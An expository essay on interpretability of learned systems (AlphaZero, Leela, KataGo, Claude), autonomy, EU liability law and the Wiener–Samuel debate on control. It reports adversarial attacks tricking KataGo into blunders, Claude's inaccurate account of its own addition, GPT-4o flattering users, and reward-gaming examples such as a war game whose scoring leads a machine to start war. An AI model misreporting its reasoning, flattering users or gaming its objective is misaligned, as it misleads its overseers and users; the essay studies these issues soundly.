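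McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from human concepts. Material (the pieces each side has) mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. By about 128,000 steps, the piece values that best fitted its evaluations were close to the conventional ones, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

Other concepts were hard to read, especially several about pawns. The network may still represent them, but spread over many activations, and the penalty in step 3 discourages a probe from using many at once.

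Even a successful probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. It also cannot show that the network uses the concept, since a layer can contain information that does not affect the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that no particular value of r² marks the point at which a network "has" a concept.

The probes' mistakes were sometimes informative. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where a probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's evaluation. The probe rated White's position too highly in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search, like Samuel's, looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for the capture. Recognizing this pattern and why it mattered required knowledge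 of both chess and chess engines.

### Look-ahead inside a network

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens to the output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, which has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess even without search. The study tested whether the network works out future moves internally or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

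The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 until White's next turn.

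Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This let Jenner and colleagues use a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affects the network's choice. Run the network on the altered position and record its activations.
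3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the effect of other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons. Replacing the activations for even the most influential of the remaining squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

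They also found part of the route this information takes. The network contains about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of them to zero would have reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or less. This weight carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

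Leela's developers programmed a search that runs outside the network, but no look-ahead inside it. They trained this version of the network to predict the results of searches by an earlier model, and it learned some look-ahead of its own. Someone who knew only the architecture and the loss could not have been sure that it had. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the "searchless" chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained may also have learned to look ahead.

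The experiment covers only 2.5% of the original puzzles, which the researchers selected because they were likely to require look-ahead. It does not show exactly how the network looks ahead, or whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

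Finding the mechanism is still not enough to predict the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network seems to solve partway through its calculation before settling on a different move. It concludes that learned priors, or general preferences among moves, override the look-ahead. A developer who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move on these puzzles.

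### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer, and used AlphaZero's search to find candidates. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rated lower. They then looked for a vector with as few non-zero weights as possible such that

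v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept should be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

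- To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether the vector was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

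Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts that passed to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, without telling them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
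|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but it drew the pawn forward and weakened the position of Black's king. As a result, White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

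The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, although the researchers divided them at random. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't compare the grandmasters' results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did when they taught the early versions of AlphaZero. They also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

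The researchers had trouble describing the concepts even after finding them. They described one roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board. The grandmasters had apparently learned some of AlphaZero's domain knowledge from examples, without anyone putting it into words.

These studies relied on chess expertise that AlphaZero had not needed for its training. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and programmed 116 more. Jenner and colleagues could recognise "knight heads", parts of Leela's network that connect squares a knight's move apart, only because they knew how a knight moves. However, they used a weaker network to find suitable changes to the puzzles automatically, which would have taken a good player a long time.

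Kramnik studied 100 games from each of three matches between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training. Before seeing the other results, he concluded that the version trained for 16,000 steps misjudged material and that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king. His conclusions match the order in which material and king safety became important in AlphaZero's evaluations. Stockfish no longer needs its hand-written evaluation to play, but researchers still need concepts like the ones in that evaluation to describe a network in chess terms.

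### A weakness that strong play had hidden

Behaviour is the easiest of the four to observe, but watching a program play may not reveal its weaknesses. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described programs trained specifically to defeat one of them, KataGo, which learned mainly through self-play. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders.

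In the best-known attack, called "cyclic", KataGo forms a ring with a group of its stones. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring, while KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save the stones. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and beat such programs consistently without help from a computer.

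Self-play was unlikely to reveal the weakness because the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to try to capture that ring when playing the other side. Ordinary matches were also unlikely to reveal the weakness, because strong opponents try to play good moves and seldom steer towards such positions.

A rough calculation shows how little even a large number of victories says about a rare mistake. If the fatal position comes up in one ordinary game in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test games is

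1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

An attacker who knows KataGo's weakness can set up the position that exposes it in almost every game. KataGo's record could be used to predict its results against opponents who were trying to play well, but not against opponents looking for its mistakes.

The weakness was hard to repair once people knew about it. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

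- training on hand-made positions that contained the weakness
- repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other
- a different type of network

Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were again cyclic.

A Go player can explain the problem in one sentence: a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. The developers had to teach this through examples, and the networks learned to avoid particular attacks without learning the general principle. People understood Go well enough to describe the faulty behaviour, but they did not understand the networks' internal workings well enough to correct it.

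### How a language model adds two numbers

A language model covers far more subjects than a chess network, and researchers have no list of concepts for it comparable to those in Stockfish. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used a method called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model, representing each step of the calculation with a small number of active "features" out of millions. They worked out what a feature stood for by looking at texts that activated it. They then mapped which features influenced which others for a single prompt, and tested parts of the map by changing features in the original model.

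When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits both results.

The model was asked how it had got the answer, and it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This description did not match the calculation the researchers had traced. The model had probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, whereas training on correct answers had shaped the way it added. A developer who relied on the model's account would have had a plausible but wrong idea of how it worked internally.

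Later in 2025, Anthropic tested more directly whether a model can report on its own activations. Researchers inserted the activations for a concept into a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Circuit tracing gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, which were mostly short and simple, so this fraction doesn't measure how much of the model's overall behaviour they understood. Even the successful maps left out part of the model's calculation, and interpreting one could take several hours.

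In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues explained a larger share of a much narrower effect, the improvement in competition mathematics produced by reinforcement learning. Their token replacements show where in the text the two models behave differently in ways that matter, but not which internal calculations led the trained model to choose different tokens.

### Comparison with software and human experts

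People also rely on ordinary software and human experts without fully understanding either. It may therefore seem unfair to expect more of learning systems.

Turing once wrote a small program that answered any 16-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to a new one. He knew how it produced each reply because he had written the instructions. No single person understands all of a large modern program, but usually someone understood each part when they wrote it. When the program fails, a programmer can often trace the fault to particular instructions and change them. Researchers could similarly see and change the weight on asthma in the simplest pneumonia model, but KataGo has no single instruction that makes it treat a ring of stones as safe.

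Human experts are a closer comparison, because they often cannot say how they reach a judgement. People's explanations of their own choices can also be as unreliable as Claude's account of addition. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers were much more likely to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

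People have long experience of the mistakes other people make. A person who can beat a Go champion will almost certainly notice when a large group of their own stones is being surrounded, so a few games are good evidence of their general competence. The attacks on KataGo show that the same inference can fail for a program. A hospital that tests a diagnostic system only on typical patients could make a similar mistake, because a high average score does not show that the system will handle unusual cases as a good doctor would.

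Researchers can also examine a network more closely than they can a human expert's brain or Turing's program seen from outside. They can record every activation, run the same chess position thousands of times, and change one number out of 1.5 million to see what happens. So far, though, they have explained in detail only a small part of what the largest networks do.

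## What autonomy means for a learning system and who answers for it

Developers release networks they can only partly explain, and people often call such systems autonomous. People may take the word to mean that the developers no longer answer for what a system does. Whether this is true depends on what the system is independent of.

### Knowledge, supervision and goals

In Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used AI textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. It lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives for itself.

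Russell and Norvig's example from nature is the sphex wasp, which cannot learn that the plan evolution gave her is failing. The female drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside, and then pulls the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves it a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of interruptions. Russell and Norvig don't recommend complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no initial knowledge would have to act at random. AlphaZero could begin that way because random moves in a simulated game hurt nobody.

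This definition leaves the goal to the designer. Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up, so it can get a high score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. However much the robot learned about dirt, it would still be pursuing the goal its designer set.

Autonomy can also mean working without supervision. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, defines an autonomous agent as one that acts "without human intervention" and a semi-autonomous agent as one that works with a person involved. For people, autonomy often means choosing one's own goals. Course notes from UMBC, an American university, hint at this sense by adding that an autonomous agent can always say "no".

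The table applies these three meanings to four systems.

| System | Independent of its designer's knowledge? | Works without supervision? | Chooses its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship above a set speed | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Mostly, apart from the rules and the search | Yes, during a game | No |
| A language model with fixed parameters | Largely, but it depends on the people who wrote its training text | Depends on how people use it | Only intermediate ones |
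| Lifts that keep learning from the traffic in a building | Increasingly | Yes | No |

Like the wasp, the gun follows a fixed rule. If an airliner approaches fast enough, the gun fires, as anyone who has read the rule could predict. A weapon can therefore be dangerous and unsupervised without having learned anything.

AlphaZero learned nearly all its chess for itself, but it can only choose moves. It may aim to lure a pawn forward, but only because this helps it win, and people chose winning as its goal.

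The language model is a harder case. Russell and Norvig's definition mentions only the designer, but most of the model's knowledge came from other people. Its parameters stop changing at release, yet it can still adapt during a task because its input includes a record of what it has already tried. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in this way. Unlike the wasp, a model with such a record could detect that someone keeps moving the caterpillar, though it loses what it learned once the record is gone.

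A model can also behave as if it had a goal that nobody wanted. The GPT-4o update flattered users because of the rewards used in training, not because OpenAI intended it or the model chose to.

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives the example of lifts that learn where to wait when idle. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they might learn to wait there, then stop doing so when the conference ends. The goal throughout is to keep waiting times short, but the manufacturer now knows less about how the lifts behave, because it tested them before the conference.

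### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People later argued from this that machines cannot think, because they can only do what we order them to do.

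Turing noted that Lovelace's statement does not contain the word "only". He agreed with Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had quoted the statement, that it does not rule out a machine that learns. In their view, Lovelace merely lacked evidence that the machines of her time could learn.

One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

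Surprise is weak evidence of autonomy. Turing wrote a program that replied to one 16-digit number with another, and its replies would surprise almost anyone, but it had learned nothing. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from the observer's own mind and was no credit to the machine.

Turing's argument from learning machines is stronger. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will react to anything that happens. His answer was that the rules that change are more modest and hold only for a time. He compared this to the United States Constitution, presumably because it stays much the same while lawmakers pass and repeal laws under it. AlphaZero's training code likewise stays the same while its parameters change.

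Lovelace's sentence is still true of AlphaZero if "order" includes an order to learn. Its developers knew how to order the program to play against itself, adjust its parameters and try to win, and it did so. The developers also chose winning as the goal, so her objection holds for the choice of goals.

A system can learn things that its developers did not order and do not need to know. For example, two of the four networks that McGrath and colleagues compared came to prefer the Berlin defence, a chess opening. Supervision is a separate matter, since a machine that does exactly what its programmer ordered can run unsupervised for years.

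The teacher of Turing's learning machine can give it an order without knowing what it will learn, which makes it harder to say who answers for the machine. If a machine did only what people knew how to order, this would be easy to say, because whoever gave the order would have known what the machine would do.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, then at the University of Kassel in Germany, argued that this leaves some harms for which nobody can justly answer. His argument has five steps:

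1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The manual tells operators how the machine behaves, so they answer for what happens in normal use. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
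3. Learning takes control away from the manufacturer. Nobody can read a network's parameters as they could read the rules of an expert system, and a system that learns in use keeps changing after the sale.
4. The operator does not gain the control that the manufacturer loses. The system may work too fast for a person to follow, or the operator may know less than it does.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

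One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Suppose it learns that galloping saves battery power and then injures a small child while running around a flat. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on.

Matthias accepts that people sometimes cause losses for which nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, society bears the loss. He thinks learning machines will make such cases far more common, but that society cannot do without them because simpler machines cannot manage traffic or diagnose illness well enough.

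The weak point is the third step. A manufacturer may be unable to predict a particular accident and still know roughly how many to expect. Suppose a company sells 1,000 robot dogs, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of injuring a child. The company cannot predict which dog will injure a child or when, but it should expect about 37 injuries a year. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But we do not ask for that guarantee elsewhere. We expect a drug company to find out how common bad reactions are, even though it cannot tell which patients will have them.

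The argument is stronger when the company has no basis for an estimate. If a system's parameters are fixed, developers can at least test the version customers will use, though such tests can miss a great deal, as the attacks on KataGo showed. If the system keeps learning, even the results of a thorough test may be out of date.

### Answering for the decision to release

A manufacturer may know that it cannot predict what its product will do, and it still decides whether to sell it. Matthias concedes in another footnote that a maker of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

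The manufacturer could have made the robot dog safer by adding a built-in rule that limits its speed indoors, or by letting it learn only in the factory. Its engineers would have needed to know that small children sit on the floor and cannot get out of the way quickly, but not which gait the robot would discover.

Matthias also discusses a system for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. If users know about this limitation, Matthias says, the programmers cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm. It seems more accurate to say that they are responsible for the choice and can defend it, because they knew what kind of error they were accepting and why.

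The same reasoning applies to weapons. *responsibility gaps-A*, a set of teaching notes on digital ethics, suggests that a commander who deploys a killer robot, knowing that this could lead to a war crime, may be at least partly responsible. "Partly" is fair, because risking other people's lives is usually less blameworthy than ordering their deaths. If developers tested a system carefully and it then caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, they may deserve very little blame. So this reply makes the responsibility gap much smaller but does not close it.

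It can also be hard to say who decided to release a system. OpenAI clearly had a warning from its expert testers before it released the GPT-4o update. It is much less clear how much blame any one employee deserves, since those who noticed the problem may not have been the ones who approved the release.

Another reply is that calling someone "responsible" can mean that they deserve blame, have to explain what happened, have to pay for the damage, or have to stop it from happening again. Foresight matters most for blame. A company can explain an accident, repair its robots and pay a child's medical bills even if none of its employees did anything wrong. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so his premises support only part of his conclusion. The European Union had already adopted rules in 1985 that make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products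 without proof of fault.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect their surroundings. These systems have explicit or implicit objectives, operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

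The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain these terms. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission takes autonomy to mean some independence from human involvement. A system qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it produces the output by itself. The Commission states that a system can be autonomous without machine learning and gives expert systems as an example. MYCIN, whose rules came from physicians, would therefore count as autonomous under the Act, though it has little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's definition.

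The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out operations automatically under rules written by people. But the Commission includes expert systems because they draw conclusions from the knowledge that experts have encoded. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether software is carrying out rules or drawing conclusions from them.

Adaptiveness means that a system can learn in use, so the same input can later produce a different output. The word "may" in the definition of an AI system makes adaptiveness optional, so a language model with fixed parameters can qualify, and so can lifts that keep learning.

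The definition does not require a system to choose its own goals. Developers write explicit objectives into a system, for example by rewarding AlphaZero for winning. Implicit objectives are goals that people can infer from the system's behaviour, and the Commission notes that they may arise from the training data. GPT-4o's tendency to please its users might count as one.

Matthias argues that a machine's independence reduces what its maker can answer for, but the European Commission treats that independence as a reason for the maker to do more. The Commission says that systems working with little or no human intervention in high-risk areas may create additional risks, and that providers should consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight.

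### Continued learning in the Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also called the new Product Liability Directive, sets out when people can claim compensation for harm from defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed a one-day gap in May 2026. The Directive's original text covered products first sold "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered only products from before that date, so under a literal reading neither applied to a product first sold on 9 December. Member states must bring the national laws that give effect to the Directive into force by 9 December 2026.

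A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or foresaw the harm. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, except for non-commercial free and open-source software.

The Directive deals with continued learning in several ways:

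- **Judging the defect:** Courts must consider how any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release affects the product. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), mentioned only continued learning.
- **Unexpected behaviour:** In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the articles, the European Union states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.
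- **Defects that appear later:** Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software within their control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control.
- **Major changes:** If continued learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified product counts as newly released at that moment, and a new ten-year limit on claims begins. This could bring an older product under the new rules.

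Matthias's examples show which harms these rules reach, supposing that the Directive applied to all four products.

| Example | Harm | Could someone claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A Mars vehicle that learns to judge terrain falls into a hole | Loss of the vehicle | No, because damage to the defective product itself does not count |
| A learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour | A missed business meeting | No, because purely financial loss does not count |
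| A diagnostic system reports a cancer that is not there | Distress, perhaps needless treatment | Yes, for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, if the system was defective |
| A robot dog that has learned to gallop injures a child | Physical injury | Yes, if the robot was defective |

The executive might still have a claim under a contract or other national law. The robot dog's manufacturer could not defend itself merely by showing that the robot had learned to gallop after the sale.

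The child's family would probably not know how the robot's network works. If their claim is plausible, they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proving the defect or its link to the injury is still excessively difficult, they only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. The European Union cites the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. When nobody can explain a network, the manufacturer therefore bears more of the consequences than it would under the usual standard of proof.

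Foresight still matters in one defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product was released or while it was in the manufacturer's control. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, describes this defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew.

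Developers therefore cannot use their lack of domain knowledge as a defence. Suppose a company sold software based on the pneumonia model, and a hospital followed its advice and sent home a patient with asthma. The company could not escape liability by showing that its programmers knew nothing about medicine, because physicians knew that such patients usually went straight to intensive care.

A weakness like KataGo's would be a harder case. The Go program already contained it, but nobody knew about it until researchers trained programs to look for it. A court would have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when finding it takes an attack that nobody has yet tried. Liability may also depend on the country, because member states can keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can also introduce new ones for specific product categories,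 if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

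## Whether people can control what they did not program

Liability rules determine who pays after a learning system causes harm, but preventing harm requires control, which is the ability to foresee, correct and stop what the system does. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in 1960 that learning weakens this control. His main example was Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel published a refutation four months later.

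### Wiener's argument

Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. They concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener rejected this attitude entirely. His argument has five steps:

1. Learning machines can outdo the people who programmed them.
2. Learning leaves designers and operators without an "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its decisions.
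3. The machine may act faster than people can work out what it is doing, so their understanding may come too late.
4. People who do not know that something is going wrong have no reason to intervene, even if they have the power to.
5. A machine with a faulty goal can therefore do great harm before anyone stops it.

Checkers illustrates the first two steps. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers-playing machines clearly outplayed their programmer, using tactics and even weights that nobody had foreseen. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". The loss of control was modest, since a lost game of checkers hurt nobody and Samuel could still switch the program off.

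Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long this would take. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. He also compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because the body sends no signals about its position. Similarly, an off switch does not help a supervisor who does not know when to press it.

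The damage that a machine does before it stops is roughly

damage = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 unwanted bottles a day, he ends up with about 1.8 million. A factory 1,000 times faster would make as many in a little over four hours, so he would have only that long to notice the problem.

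Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, whose rules for winning could give it the wrong goal.

Suppose a war game awards 3 points for each enemy launch site destroyed and deducts 1 for each city lost at home. A strategy that destroys 40 sites and loses 30 cities scores 90 points, while one that avoids war scores zero, so a machine trained on this game would learn to start the war. Wiener warned of this kind of "nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. He advised anyone using a machine they could not interrupt to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

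The point about goals is older than Samuel's program and does not depend on learning. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay drafted in 1949 in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what we ask and not "what we ought to ask them to do". Learning makes the problem worse because the designer specifies only the goal and the machine finds the means. Someone who reads a hand-written war plan can object to the line about the 30 cities, but the parameters of a trained network contain no such line.

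### Samuel's refutation

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of Samuel's reply, published in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer specified.

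Samuel's checkers program fits this description well. He had written everything, including the aim of winning, that might lead an opponent to say the program was trying to control the centre.

Samuel accepted that a more advanced machine could modify the rules by which it derives its intentions, or the way it modifies those rules, and could even design a better machine. But he argued that at every level, someone must first have told the machine how to proceed. Adding levels extends the process of carrying out human wishes, and he saw no point at which the machine would gain a will of its own. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

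This is a good answer to some of what Wiener wrote. He had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and had revived the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule over people. Slaves have wishes of their own, so readers may imagine from the comparison that machines do too, but nothing in the checkers program supported that idea.

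But none of the five steps involves a will. The war machine could fit Samuel's description completely, with every intention derived from the scoring rules by a procedure that people wrote, and still start the war. Samuel had made the point about goals himself when he noted that his program would learn to lose if someone reversed the sign of its main term. He explained where a machine's aims come from, but Wiener had asked whether people would find out in time what those aims led to.

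Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what follows from the claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Samuel meant that everything the machine does follows from its instructions and data. The people Wiener was criticising took this to mean that programmers know what their machine will do. In *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, Wiener accepted that "in one sense" a designer builds in a machine's unexpected intelligence, but added that Samuel could easily have beaten his program if he had foreseen all its new habits.

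According to Wiener, after about a day of training the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel, who was no expert, then had more instruction and practice and was able to win again. This supports both sides, because Samuel lost his advantage over a machine whose every rule he had written, but regained it by learning more about checkers. He could do so because checkers is a small domain and the program waited for his next move.

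Wiener also suspected that some people would welcome a machine they could not understand, because they could blame it for a dangerous decision. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. Matthias later treated the responsibility gap as a real consequence of learning rather than an excuse.

The unpredictability that worried Wiener had attracted other researchers to machine learning. The historian Mendon-Plasek writes in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that before the 1980s researchers often justified machine learning by its perceived capacity for "originality". They would have had little use for a pattern recogniser that could handle only what its programmer had foreseen.

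Samuel kept his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce unemployment caused by technology. In March 1981, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's early papers (Samuel, 1981). He called that paper level-headed but accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified.

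In the same drafts, Samuel endorsed Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the danger of machines comes from no independent will, and that they are merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's 1960 argument also relies only on such human failings, since a badly scored war game is one of them. By 1981, hardly any learning machine controlled anything important, so the absence of disasters was weak evidence against Wiener.

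### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

Wiener's argument depends on how much time people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating a version of this question since 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI system would eventually improve so much within weeks or hours that it far surpassed everything else in the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread over many organisations, because he thought being good at many things requires a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts.

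AlphaGo Zero mastered Go with almost no domain knowledge from its developers. As Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017, this was evidence for his side in three ways:

- People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and a system that discarded all of it became stronger. Hanson had expected such knowledge to hold back rapid gains.
- One laboratory did this with a simple design, without needing parts from many specialised companies.
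- In about two years, programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human. They did not have to redesign themselves to do it.

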